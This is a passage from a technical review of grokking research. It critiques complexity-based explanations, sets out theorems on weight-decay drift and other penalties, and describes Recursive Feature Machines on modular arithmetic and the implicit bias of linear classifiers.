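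The revised, narrower claim is more accurate but harder to refute. A single case of grokking without a penalty contradicted the 2023 theory, but the revised claim allows it as another route to grokking. A model that met all the conditions and still did not grok would be a counterexample to the revised claim, but recognising one requires a way to tell which solutions are accessible.

### What counts as accessible

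Miller and colleagues give no measure of accessibility, and they use the idea in at least two senses. When they discuss initial weights, accessibility depends on where the search starts. When they discuss concealment, it depends on the number of solutions, because each useless input adds ways to fit the data by chance, while the most general solution still ignores all the useless inputs. The two senses can conflict, because in overparameterised linear regression without a penalty, gradient descent goes to the exact solution nearest its starting point, however many others there are.

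The argument also risks being circular. If "inaccessible" only means that training takes a long time to reach a solution, the argument amounts to the claim that training first finds a solution that generalises badly and later finds one that generalises well, which is close to the definition of grokking.

Without an independent measure of complexity and accessibility, the account can be made to fit almost any result. If a model generalises promptly, a proponent can say that simple solutions were accessible. If it never generalises, they can say that there was no suitable path to a simple solution, or that simple solutions were not better for that task. If it groks without a complexity penalty, they can say that it reached a simple solution by another route.

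### Weight norm and circuits as special cases

In an appendix, Miller and colleagues present the weight-norm and circuit explanations as examples of the complexity route. The weight norm measures complexity, so a network that starts with large weights first finds a complicated solution. The Goldilocks zone in *Omnigrok* is then a region of low error and low complexity. This is consistent with the L-shaped training loss if the zone lies close to the smallest norm at which the network can still fit the data.

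The complexity account no longer requires a spherical zone, and it also applies to models that do not search over weights. But it lacks the formula for the delay that Liu and colleagues could test by varying λ. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the account predicts only that the change will be slow.

For circuits, the account treats memorising networks as complex and networks with a general representation as simple. Miller and colleagues assume that the simplest solutions generalise better. They infer that a representation that generalises should be simpler "under an appropriate complexity measure", and that the Goldilocks zone must have low complexity because networks there generalise well. Neither conclusion follows from the assumption, since complicated solutions might also generalise well. Showing that the circuit is simple would require measuring its complexity.

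Nanda and colleagues gave a more specific reason to expect this, which they labelled as speculation. The complexity of memorising grows with the number of training examples, while the complexity of their trigonometric circuit stays the same. Memorising is therefore the simpler way to fit the data until the number of examples passes some threshold, after which the circuit is simpler. Ungrokking, the loss of generalisation on too little data, is consistent with such a threshold.

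The translation also leaves out the circuit, whose growth Nanda and colleagues could measure during the delay, and their explanation for the abrupt jump. They suggest that the removal of memorised answers speeds up as the general solution develops faster. The complexity account doesn't explain why the improvement is sudden, and its only measure of progress during the delay is the fall in complexity.

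### Seven measures of complexity

Miller and colleagues relate their measures to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given model. No procedure can compute this length in general, so they approximate it. They argue that if the weights follow a normal distribution, the length is about half the sum of the squared weights plus a constant, so weight decay also minimises this approximate length.

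The derivation is flawed because it uses the entropy of a standard normal distribution, which is a fixed number that does not depend on a network's weights. The length of a message that transmits the weights in a code designed for that distribution does grow with the squared weights, but it can differ greatly from the length of the shortest program that produces them. For example, a network whose weights all equal 1,000 has a huge norm, but a very short program can produce it.

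Other researchers have measured a network's complexity without making it part of the training objective. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark introduced the linear mapping number, which roughly counts the linear pieces in a network's function, and found that it decreased as networks generalised. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues compressed networks, discarding some detail, and used the compressed size as an upper limit on their complexity. On modular multiplication, this measure rose while a regularised network memorised its training data and fell as it generalised. It stayed high in a network without regularisation, which never generalised.

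The complexity route implies this pattern, but regularisation could have made the network both simpler and better at generalising without one causing the other. Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors can stop unregularised networks from learning, so a network that stays complex may have stopped learning for that reason. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) describes similar falls in geometric and algorithmic measures of complexity in modular arithmetic. For transformers, it presents the trade-off between fit and complexity as a hypothesis, not a proof about stochastic gradient descent.

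| Measure | Model | Does training minimise it directly? | Is its meaning fixed during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | Linear regression and networks with weight decay | Yes | Yes |
| KL divergence from a fixed prior | Bayesian network | Yes | Yes |
| KL divergence from an adjustable prior | Gaussian process classifier | Yes | No, because the prior changes |
| Half the log determinant of K | Gaussian process regression | Yes | Yes |
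| Half the log determinant of B (Laplace's method) | Gaussian process classifier | No | Yes |
| Linear mapping number | Neural network | No | Yes |
| Size after lossy compression | Neural network | No | Yes |

Only a quantity in the training objective can guide the search as the complexity route requires. A fall in the linear mapping number or the compressed size can show that a network became simpler, but not that it generalised because training favoured simplicity.

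A model can also be simple by one measure and complex by another. A network with large random weights is complex by weight norm before training begins, whereas the compressed size that DeMoss and colleagues measured was low at first and rose during memorisation.

In Gaussian process regression, the negative log marginal likelihood can be divided into error and complexity in two natural ways. The usual division is into data fit and ½log|K|. The other is into the negative log probability of the targets, averaged over the posterior distribution of functions, and the KL divergence of that posterior from the prior. The two complexity terms can move in opposite directions, as the two-point example showed, so a researcher who chooses a complexity measure after seeing the results can often find one that fell at the right time.

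### Drift along the solutions that fit

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, gave a rigorous account of the slow pull towards simpler solutions when the penalty is weight decay. They studied gradient flow on a general training loss, assuming that the loss is smooth and that training without the penalty settles at finite weights. They also assumed that the solutions around that point form a smooth surface, and that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction leading away from the surface.

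They proved that training then separates into two phases as λ approaches zero. At first, the weights follow almost the same path as without weight decay until they reach the surface of solutions. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift along this surface in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, but the training loss counteracts the part of the pull that would worsen the fit, so only the part along the surface moves the weights.

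Along the surface, the training loss stays constant while the norm falls, so the theorem gives the path that Miller and colleagues had to assume. In overparameterised linear regression, the fast phase ends at the exact solution nearest the starting point, and the slow phase then moves to the one with the smallest norm. In the two-weight example, these solutions are (1, 3) and (1, 0).

Boursier and colleagues also trained a model to fill in the missing entries of a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, meaning that every row was a combination of the same three patterns. The model saw half of the entries. It was a product of two smaller matrices and could combine up to ten patterns. With λ = 0.001, the training loss soon dropped to near zero while the error on the full matrix stayed high. Weight decay then slowly removed all but three of the model's patterns, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered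 the true matrix. Reducing the norm of the two factors favours low-rank matrices, so it led to the right answer on this task.

Boursier and colleagues emphasise that their theorem is purely about optimisation and does not by itself imply a lower test loss. The link to generalisation is still an assumption about the task. Miller and colleagues make that assumption about solutions of minimal possible complexity, but the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches such a solution. The weights approach points where no small movement along the surface gives a first-order reduction in the norm, but these points need not have the smallest norm of all.

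The theorem excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because without a penalty their weights grow forever. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The linear student of Levi and colleagues is a counterexample under the loose definition of grokking. It has only one exact solution, so there is no surface of solutions for the weights to drift along, and its whole delay occurs in what the theorem treats as the fast phase.

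### Penalties other than weight decay

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau proved a related result for a broad class of penalties, under a condition on the training loss near the starting point. If the penalty is weak, gradient descent first makes the training error small while the weights stay close to their starting values. The penalty then comes close to its lowest value among the exact solutions after a further number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ), where η is the learning rate and β is the penalty's strength.

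The theorem also suggests a way to measure accessibility. It gives the number of further steps as D²/(ηβδ), where D is the distance from the memorising solution to the nearest minimum of the whole objective, and δ sets how close the penalty must come to its lowest value. The two-weight example shows that this number can only be an upper limit, although Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues state that it is both sufficient and necessary. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the formula gives nearly 900,000 steps for w₂ to fall from 3 to 0.1, but it takes only about 3,400.

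The effect of distance on the delay depends on the penalty. Weight decay shrinks w₂ by a fixed fraction at each step, while an ℓ₁ penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights, shrinks it by a fixed amount. With β at 0.01 for both, reducing w₂ from 3 to 0.1 takes 3,400 steps under weight decay and 2,900 under the ℓ₁ penalty. Starting from 30 instead takes 5,700 steps under weight decay and 29,900 under the ℓ₁ penalty.

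This makes the effect of concealment harder to explain. If each useless input starts with a random weight of similar size, the squared distance from the starting point to a solution that ignores these inputs grows in proportion to their number. Weight decay would then take only logarithmically longer to shrink those weights. In the concealed arithmetic tasks, Miller and colleagues found that the gap grew roughly exponentially. This is not a contradiction, because their networks were not linear, but distance alone does not explain their result.

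The choice of penalty can also determine whether a model generalises at all. Suppose the correct answer is always x₂, and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 2. A linear model with weights (0, 1) follows the true rule, but the weights (0.4, 0.8) also fit the example. Weight decay measures complexity by the sum of squared weights, so it favours (0.4, 0.8), with a sum of 0.8, over (0, 1), with a sum of 1. The ℓ₁ penalty favours the correct weights because it uses the sum of absolute values, which is 1 for (0, 1) and 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8).

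Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues studied a larger problem of this kind, with 100 weights and 30 training examples. Only five of the weights were non-zero in the true rule. With a weak ℓ₁ penalty, the training error fell to about one millionth, and the model reached the true weights only much later. In one variant, they moved the weights back to an exact fit after every step. The training error was then zero after a single step, but the model still reached the true weights late, so the delay in this variant must come from the slow reduction of the penalty.

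Weight decay alone cannot solve this problem, for the same reason it could not recover a random teacher in the overparameterised model of Levi and colleagues. With random inputs, about 70 per cent of the squared length of the true weights lies in unseen directions on average. When the weights started large, weight decay still produced a late, abrupt fall in the error, but the model remained far from the true solution. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding". Training reduced the complexity it was minimising, but the model never generalised.

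They found similar delays in a neural network trained on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 97. Weight decay, the ℓ₁ penalty and a penalty favouring low-rank weight matrices all led to grokking, and the delay grew as ηβ shrank. With the ℓ₁ penalty, the sum of squared weights increased even though the network generalised. A defender of the complexity route can reply that the relevant complexity is the one the penalty measures, which is fair here because the experimenters chose that penalty before training.

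In a task where a student network learns to imitate a teacher, one of the penalties measured the mismatch between the slopes of the two networks' functions at the training inputs, rather than complexity. This penalty gives the student more information about the right answer and doesn't favour simple functions, but a larger ηβ again shortened the delay. A delay proportional to 1/(ηβ) is therefore not evidence that simplicity is the cause, since a weak second objective of another kind can produce similar behaviour if reducing it improves the predictions.

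Neither theorem directly covers the Gaussian processes that led Miller and colleagues to look for a new explanation. Both describe a penalty that is weak compared with the error, while the marginal likelihood gives the complexity term a fixed weight. In the two-point regression example, the delay hardly depended on the complexity term.

### Predictions that could fail

The account becomes testable when a researcher specifies the complexity measure and the penalty before training. If a weak penalty causes the delay by slowly pulling the model towards simpler solutions, a penalty ten times weaker should make the delay about ten times longer. Liu and colleagues found this relation for weight decay. In the linear student of Levi and colleagues, weight decay does not change the delay as long as the student still reaches the accuracy threshold, so that delay must have a different cause. Miller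 and colleagues do not report this test, but their linear model would probably show the same relation, since only the penalty can shrink its weights in directions that the training data do not cover.

A second prediction is that the chosen measure of complexity decreases after the model fits its training data and before it generalises. The weight norm fails this test as a general measure, because it rose in the networks that Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues trained with the ℓ₁ penalty and in those that Prieto and colleagues trained without regularisation. The prediction may still hold for a different measure, but the test is only informative if the researcher chooses the measure in advance and accepts the result.

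The assumption about simple solutions can also be tested. If the true solution is complex according to the chosen measure, penalizing that kind of complexity should not lead the model to it. The experiments on sparse weights confirm this for weight decay. Miller and colleagues did not include a task chosen to violate their assumption, but they could have made the target in their linear experiment depend strongly on sin(100x) and started the model at the correct weights. The penalty should then have made the model's predictions worse.

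### How much special settings can explain

Even if the account is right about these experiments, it may not matter much for ordinary machine learning. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that there is little evidence that many of the surprising phenomena studied in deep learning appear in real applications. They consider it inefficient to explain each one separately, but think such phenomena can help researchers refine broad theories. Miller and colleagues used only synthetic data, but they suggest that real tasks may contain useless inputs like those they added, and that practitioners who encounter grokking could reduce it by changing the initial weights.

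The complexity account is the kind of broad theory that Jeffares and van der Schaar want to refine. But an experiment in an artificial setting can refine a theory only if its result could have contradicted the theory. The linear experiment with two training points was unlikely to do so, because its starting weights made a delay in generalisation almost certain. In the sparse-weight experiments, weight decay reduced complexity without making the model generalise, which led to a correction of the account.

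## Kernel machines that learn which inputs matter, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues reported grokking in a kernel method in *Emergence in Non-Neural Models* (final version 2025). The method has no hidden layers, gradient descent or explicit penalty on complexity. It fits its training data exactly at every stage, so training error cannot guide it from bad predictions to good ones. This makes the result hard to explain with the complexity account or several earlier explanations.

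### One round of a Recursive Feature Machine

The method is the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which Radhakrishnan and co-authors had developed earlier. An ordinary kernel machine keeps one measure of similarity throughout. An RFM puts a square matrix M into that measure, with one row and one column per input, and changes M after each fit. Mallinar and colleagues used two kernels:

quadratic: k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²

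Gaussian: k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L), with L = 2.5

M starts as the identity matrix, so all inputs count equally. Each round has four steps.

1. Solve the kernel regression exactly. If K contains the kernel values between training inputs and y the targets, the coefficients are α = K⁻¹y, and the fitted function passes through every target.
2. At each training input, compute the gradient of the fitted function, which is the list of its slopes along the inputs. Gradient descent uses the slopes of a loss along the weights, which are a different thing.
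3. Form the outer product of each gradient with itself. Its entry in row i and column j is the slope along input i times the slope along input j. Average these matrices over the training examples, after adding them up over the outputs if there are several. The result is the average gradient outer product (AGOP).
4. Take the matrix square root of the AGOP and use it as the new M.

Suppose there are two inputs and the first fit is f(x) = 3x₁. The gradient is (3, 0) everywhere, so the AGOP has a 9 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its square root has a 3 in that corner instead. In the next round, the squared distance between two examples is 3(x₁ − x₁′)², so examples that differ only in x₂ now count as identical.

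The off-diagonal entries of the AGOP let an RFM combine inputs as well as drop them. If the first fit is x₁ + x₂, all four entries are 1, and the new squared distance between two examples depends only on the difference between their sums. The examples (1, 4) and (2, 3), which both sum to 5, then count as identical.

M is closely related to the lengthscales of a Gaussian process, although Mallinar and colleagues do not make the comparison. In the Gaussian kernel, a diagonal entry m has the same effect as a lengthscale of √(L/(2m)), so an entry of zero is equivalent to an infinite lengthscale. The useless inputs in the concealed parity task lost their influence in much the same way. But separate lengthscales correspond to a diagonal matrix, which can stretch or shrink inputs but not combine them. A further difference is that a Gaussian process adjusts its lengthscales to raise the marginal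 likelihood, whereas the RFM update follows a recipe with no stated objective.

### Modular arithmetic with zero training error

The tasks were addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. As in the concealed arithmetic tasks, each number had one input for each of its possible values, so each pair had 122 inputs. The model had one output for each possible answer.

The initial kernel suits this encoding badly. With M equal to the identity, the quadratic kernel gives two pairs a similarity of 4 if they are the same, 1 if they share one number in the same position, and 0 if they share none. Two different pairs with the same sum, such as (6, 8) and (5, 9), never share a number in the same position, because changing just one number changes the sum. Every training pair with a similarity of 1 to a new pair therefore has a different answer. The Gaussian kernel has the same problem,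 with similarities of 0.45 for one shared number and 0.20 for none.

The first fit therefore gets every training pair right and almost no unseen pair. With the quadratic kernel, Mallinar and colleagues found that test accuracy and test loss hardly changed for about eight rounds. Then the loss fell sharply and accuracy rose to 100 per cent, all within 30 rounds. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) reproduced the result with both kernels in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, training on a random half of the table. With a modulus of 97 and a Gaussian kernel, the machines needed about a quarter of the table for training.

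The grokking gap is therefore around ten rounds. That number is not comparable to the million steps of the original division experiment, because each round solves the whole fitting problem from scratch. The run comes closer to Xu and colleagues' strict definition of grokking than Levi and colleagues' linear student does, because its test error stays high while its training error is zero.

The test loss here stays flat and then drops, whereas the loss in the linear student fell from the start. To check whether averaging over 61 outputs hid steady progress on the one that matters, Mallinar and colleagues plotted the loss on the correct answer's output separately. It closely followed the total loss, with the same plateau and drop. This is good evidence that the delay in this task does not come from the choice of measure, contrary to the claim that grokking is an artefact of accuracy thresholds.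 They concede that the result is different when the horizontal axis is the amount of training data. Final accuracy then rises abruptly near a quarter of the table, but final test loss improves gradually, so the abrupt rise may well be an artefact.

### Stripes that link pairs with the same answer

Something does change during the plateau, namely the matrix M. For addition, its final form has four blocks of 61 by 61:

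| | First number of the other pair | Second number of the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| First number | A | Cᵀ |
| Second number | C | A |

Block A has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. Block C is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Each entry therefore depends only on its column number minus its row number, which gives the block diagonal stripes.

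A short calculation shows how the stripes help. Take two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) that share no number in the same position, and let c(k) be the value on the stripe where column minus row equals k. Apart from a constant, xᵀMx′ is then

c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b).

For (6, 8) and (5, 9), which have the same sum, both terms are c(−3). For (6, 8) and (5, 10), which have different sums, the terms are c(−4) and c(−3). Two pairs with the same sum always add one stripe value twice, while two pairs with different sums add two different values. The quadratic kernel squares the total. If the stripe values vary independently around zero and the constant is negligible, the average square is twice as large when the sums match. The kernel has begun to treat pairs with the same answer as alike, which it could not do at the start. No setting of separate lengthscales could produce this effect, because it depends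 on off-diagonal entries.

For subtraction, the stripes run along the other diagonals. For multiplication and division, the matrix looks patternless, as if the machine had learned nothing orderly, until the numbers are reordered. Each of the 60 non-zero numbers modulo 61 is a power of 2, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Sorting the rows and columns by exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition, and the stripes appear.

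Mallinar and colleagues tracked the change with two "hidden progress measures". Circulant deviation is the variation along the wrapped diagonals of C, divided by the squared size of C, and equals zero for a perfect circulant. AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the current feature matrix and the final one. Both improved almost linearly over roughly the first ten rounds, while the test loss was flat. Alignment is weaker evidence than circulant deviation, which measures a structure with a known use. A sequence of matrices that settles down will usually become more similar to its final matrix, whether or not that matrix predicts well. Neither measure could have been used to predict the jump, because alignment requires the final matrix and circulant deviation requires an understanding of the solution.

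The stripes also connect RFMs to the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of waves, and it turns any circulant matrix into a diagonal one. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant blocks computes modular subtraction by the Fourier method, which multiplies the transforms of the two numbers and compares the product with each candidate answer. The transformer uses trigonometric identities to carry out the same method for addition, and the proof extends to addition with a small change.

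The theorem covers a narrower case than the experiments, with matrices set by hand, a separate matrix for each answer, and training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs. It shows that circulant features can implement the Fourier method, but not that an RFM will find them from part of the table. Mallinar and colleagues only conjecture that the same representation explains the success of their trained machines.

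### Features supplied in advance

If the slow search for stripes causes the delay, a kernel that has stripes from the start should avoid it. Mallinar and colleagues filled block C with stripes whose values they drew at random between 0 and 1, transformed the inputs accordingly, and fitted an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine once. It learned addition and multiplication modulo 61 and outperformed RFMs that learned their own features. Random stripe values were enough, which fits the calculation above, which only requires the values to differ.

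This is the strongest experiment in the paper because it manipulates the supposed cause. The transformation also helped neural networks. When trained on 17.5 per cent of the table, networks given transformed inputs reached full test accuracy within several hundred epochs and with little delay, while networks given the usual inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

The result also clarifies why fixed kernels fail on modular arithmetic. Gromov stated in 2023 that models with random, fixed features, such as infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime, do not grok modular tasks, but he showed no experiment. The first round of an RFM is a direct example, because it is an ordinary kernel machine and it fails. A theorem by Mohamadi and colleagues explains the failure on a closely related version of the task, but only for kernels that treat all labels alike. This excludes a kernel with random stripes,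 which has built into it that 6 comes just after 5. That kernel is also fixed before training, but it generalises at once. So fixed kernels fail without the order of the numbers built in, and an RFM has to recover that order from the training data.

### Which explanations the result excludes

Mallinar and colleagues conclude that explanations based on the size of the weights, the efficiency of circuits or a particular optimiser cannot account for their results. They are right about RFMs, which have no weight decay, no memorising circuit competing with a more efficient one, and no optimiser that could become unstable. These explanations therefore fail as general theories of grokking.

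An RFM learns the right features even when it has no training loss left to lower. A simpler suggestion therefore fails too, Gromov's proposal that once a network's training loss is low enough, the network can lower it further only by learning the right features.

Mallinar and colleagues also reject the lazy-to-rich explanation, but here the case is less clear. An RFM does begin with an unsuitable fixed kernel that fits the data, and it does generalise once the kernel has adapted to the task. But it has no waiting period, because its features improve from the first rounds. Their evidence from networks is mixed, because circulant deviation began to improve late for addition and subtraction but not for multiplication and division. Tomàs and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, suggest however that the RFM's shift from a kernel that treats all labels alike to one aligned with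 the problem may correspond to the transition from lazy to rich training, though they do not prove it.

One network experiment complicates the case against weight decay. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 61 with 40 per cent of the table, using plain stochastic gradient descent and squared error. The networks did not reach full test accuracy without regularisation. They did with either weight decay or a penalty on the trace of the AGOP, which is the average squared slope of the network's function. Softmax collapse cannot explain the failure, because squared error involves no softmax. Gromov's networks grokked under similar conditions without any penalty, but with 49 per cent of the table, so regularisation may have mattered here because there was less data.

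### The norm of an exact fit

An RFM has an implicit bias towards simple solutions, even without an explicit penalty. As in a noise-free Gaussian process, each fit has the smallest norm of all the functions that pass through the targets, and yᵀK⁻¹y is the square of that norm. A defender of the complexity account could propose that the norm falls from round to round until the machine generalises.

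Mallinar and colleagues do not report the norm across rounds, and the raw values would be hard to interpret because the kernel that defines the norm changes each round. With the quadratic kernel, for example, doubling every entry of M divides the squared norm by four without changing any predictions.

A better measure might add the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, to the squared norm. Under the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀMx′, if the first fit is 3x₁, its squared norm falls from 9 to 3 after one update of M, but if the first fit is 0.1x₁, the squared norm rises from 0.01 to 0.1. With the trace added, the total falls in both cases, from 11 to 6 and from 2.01 to 0.2.

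With a linear kernel, this total can never rise. Step 1 finds the exact fit with the smallest norm for the current M, and taking the square root of the AGOP gives the M that minimises the total for the current fit. Alternating between the two therefore reduces a specific measure of complexity while the training error stays at zero. After each update, the total equals twice the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix, a penalty known to favour low-rank solutions. This agrees with a theorem cited by Mallinar and colleagues that linear RFMs can recover low-rank matrices from some of their entries.

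The argument does not hold for the quadratic and Gaussian kernels, whose fitted functions have different slopes at different points. The learned features are another reason for caution. Mallinar and colleagues construct a solution to modular addition that depends on only four combinations of the 122 inputs. It places each number on a circle and multiplies the two positions as complex numbers. Their machines and networks instead learned circulant features, which have much higher rank. If some measure of complexity falls while an RFM groks, it is not the rank of M. Measuring yᵀK⁻¹y with the trace of M held constant would be one way to look for such a measure, and it would take little compute because the runs last only 30 rounds.

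### Training sets that are too symmetrical

The later paper by Tomàs and colleagues shows that an RFM can fail even when trained on 98 per cent of the table. They trained on every addition pair modulo 61 except the 61 doubles, such as (5, 5), and tested on the doubles. Test accuracy was 0 per cent. When they moved one randomly chosen training pair to the test set, accuracy with the Gaussian kernel rose to 98 per cent.

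The explanation depends on symmetry. Swapping the numbers in a pair leaves their sum unchanged, and so does replacing (a, b) with (b − k, a + k) for any k, which Tomàs and colleagues call a reflection. Each reflection leaves some pairs unchanged, and for the plain swap (k = 0) these are the doubles. When the doubles are held out, every remaining pair has its mirror image in the training set. Removing one pair at random breaks this symmetry because its partner stays behind, but removing pairs together with their mirror images preserves it. Accuracy stayed near zero however many pairs the researchers removed with their mirror images.

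| Task | Kernel | No pairs moved | After moving some | After moving more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Gaussian | 0% | 98% (1 pair) | |
| Addition | Quadratic | 0% | 62% (100 pairs) | 91% (200 pairs) |
| Multiplication | Gaussian | 0% | 13% (10 pairs) | 98% (20 pairs) |
| Multiplication | Quadratic | 0% | 65% (100 pairs) | 97% (200 pairs) |

For multiplication, the researchers held out the pairs that a different reflection leaves in place. The quadratic kernel needed far more disruption than the Gaussian one, and they do not know why.

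In a failed addition run, block C of the learned matrix has one prominent stripe, for the plain swap, instead of many stripes with different values. The kernel has learned only that (a, b) and (b, a) belong together. That is enough to link the training pairs to one another, but a double (a, a) is unchanged by the swap, so the swap links it to no other pair. A block with a single stripe is still a perfect circulant, so a low circulant deviation alone does not guarantee that a machine will generalise.

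Tomàs and colleagues then tested this reasoning. They started an RFM with a one-stripe matrix from a failed run and trained it on a random half of the addition table modulo 29. If the RFM could use only that one symmetry, it should answer an unseen pair correctly exactly when the pair's mirror image was in the training set. This prediction was right for every unseen pair, for both reflections they show.

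They have no proof of why a symmetrical training set prevents the machine from generalising. Breaking the symmetry of the data is not always necessary, since starting from a matrix that encodes a different reflection also restored full accuracy on the held-out pairs. The analysis applies to addition in Abelian groups, where the order of the two elements does not matter and the symmetries alone determine which pairs have the same answer. Most datasets, such as handwritten digits, do not have this property. Even in this narrow setting, the results count against any account that predicts generalisation from the quantity of data alone.

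### How far the resemblance to networks goes

On clean data, RFMs and networks learn much the same features. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on the same four tasks and found stripes in the first-layer weights as well. The matrix W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ holds those weights, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the square root of the network's own AGOP.

RFMs resemble networks less when the training data are imperfect. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis from the same university, Pasternak (2025) reproduced grokking in RFMs and then mislabelled some of the training pairs. As the mislabelled share rose to 32 per cent, the networks' test accuracy stayed above 80 per cent, while that of the RFMs fell to 68 percentage points below it. RFMs also did much worse when the training pairs were drawn at random with repetition, which hardly affected the networks.

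Pasternak traced most of the gap to feature learning. An ordinary kernel machine that used the first-layer features of a network trained with 16 per cent wrong answers was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level, better than the network itself. Random stripes also helped a lot. So exact fitting can tolerate wrong answers if the features are good, but the AGOP of a function that passes through wrong answers is a poor guide to good features. A modified RFM, which transforms the targets, averages successive matrices and adds a stronger ridge penalty, closed 64 per cent of the gap on average in the tests with wrong answers. Because it makes several changes at once, it is unclear which matters most.

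*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) changes the update rule by replacing the AGOP with a different matrix computed from the fit, and reports that averaging each new matrix with the previous one helps on modular arithmetic. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues accelerate grokking in networks by pushing the slopes at each training input to line up with that input. They also apply the idea to RFMs, but only to make predictions on tabular data more robust, so it remains untested on grokking in kernel machines.

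In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) use an entropy between 0 and 1 to measure how evenly the variation in a transformer's last hidden layer spreads over its possible directions. In all ten runs on modular arithmetic, this entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier. RFMs also grok but have no hidden layer in which to measure this entropy, so the researchers do not claim that the fall is necessary for grokking in general. They conjecture that both kinds of model grok by discovering features relevant to the task, but leave open whether a similar quantity falls in the AGOP. Such a quantity need not fall, because the circulant features that RFMs learn are spread over many directions.

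## Linear classifiers without a complexity penalty, 2024 to 2026

Recursive Feature Machines generalise late without a complexity penalty, although each of their fits is the smallest function that passes through the targets. Linear classifiers pose a similar puzzle and are easier to analyse. When gradient descent trains one on the logistic loss, the objective does not favour any one boundary over others that separate the classes equally well, yet training slowly approaches a particular one. Beck and colleagues showed that such a classifier can generalise long after fitting its training data. Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression*, found a delay with as few as two inputs, but only on test data unlike the training data.

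### Logistic loss and the maximum-margin boundary

A linear classifier takes the sign of w·x + b, where x contains the inputs and w their weights. The constant b is the intercept, which shifts the boundary away from the origin. Many papers call it the bias, but it has nothing to do with implicit bias. Multiplying w·x + b by the correct label (1 or −1) gives a score m, which is positive when the prediction is right. Two common losses depend only on this score:

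logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

exponential loss = e^(−m)

The logistic and exponential losses are almost equal for large scores (both are about 0.0067 at m = 5), so theorists often use the simpler exponential loss to study late training.

Training data are linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Scaling up those weights lowers the loss without changing any answer, so the weights never stop growing, as in the networks that Prieto and colleagues studied. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at zero and train with the exponential loss on one example with input 1 and label 1. The weight at training time t is then ln(1 + t), so each further unit of growth takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

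The position of the boundary depends only on the direction of the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where that direction ends up. For a classifier without an intercept and a small enough learning rate, they showed that

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ defines the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Those nearest examples are the support vectors, and their distance from the boundary is the margin.

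The support vectors determine the result because each example affects the gradient in proportion to e^(−m), where m is the example's score. Late in training, a support vector has a score of about ln t at step t, which gives a factor of about 1/t. An example twice as far from the boundary has a factor of about 1/t², so at step 1,000 it has about a thousandth of a support vector's influence.

The preference for the maximum-margin boundary is an implicit bias, meaning it comes from the training procedure and not from a penalty. The objective includes neither the margin nor the length of the weights. The bias holds for any starting point, but Soudry and colleagues stress that it is specific to gradient descent and that Adam changes it.

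The training loss falls like 1/t, while the direction of the weights approaches its limit only like 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues use this difference to explain why further training can help after the training error reaches zero, even while the validation loss is rising. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), standard theorems link a large margin to good performance on new data. But a slow approach to the best boundary doesn't guarantee a noticeable delay in generalisation, because the classifier may perform well on new data long before it reaches that boundary.

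### One useful input among many noisy ones

In the main model that Beck and colleagues analysed, each example has one useful input, μ for one class and −μ for the other, and d inputs of normally distributed noise. The classifier has no intercept. The training set has N examples, and the dimension ratio is r = d/N. Training and test examples come from the same distribution.

Multiplying each example by its label gives every example the same useful input and leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged. With inputs measured in units of μ, the score is b + S·z, where b is now the weight on the useful input, S contains the weights on the noise and z is the noise itself. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in these units, accuracy on new examples is

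Φ(b/(σ‖S‖)),

where ‖S‖ is the length of S and Φ(u) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below u. Accuracy reaches 95 per cent when b is 1.64 times σ‖S‖.

The classifier's final accuracy depends on whether the noise inputs alone can separate the training examples, meaning that some S makes S·z positive for every example. By Wendel's 1962 theorem, the probability that such an S exists for N examples with d noise inputs equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 100 examples, it is about 2 per cent for 40 noise inputs and about 98 per cent for 60. As the dataset grows, this rise sharpens into a threshold at r = d/N = 1/2.

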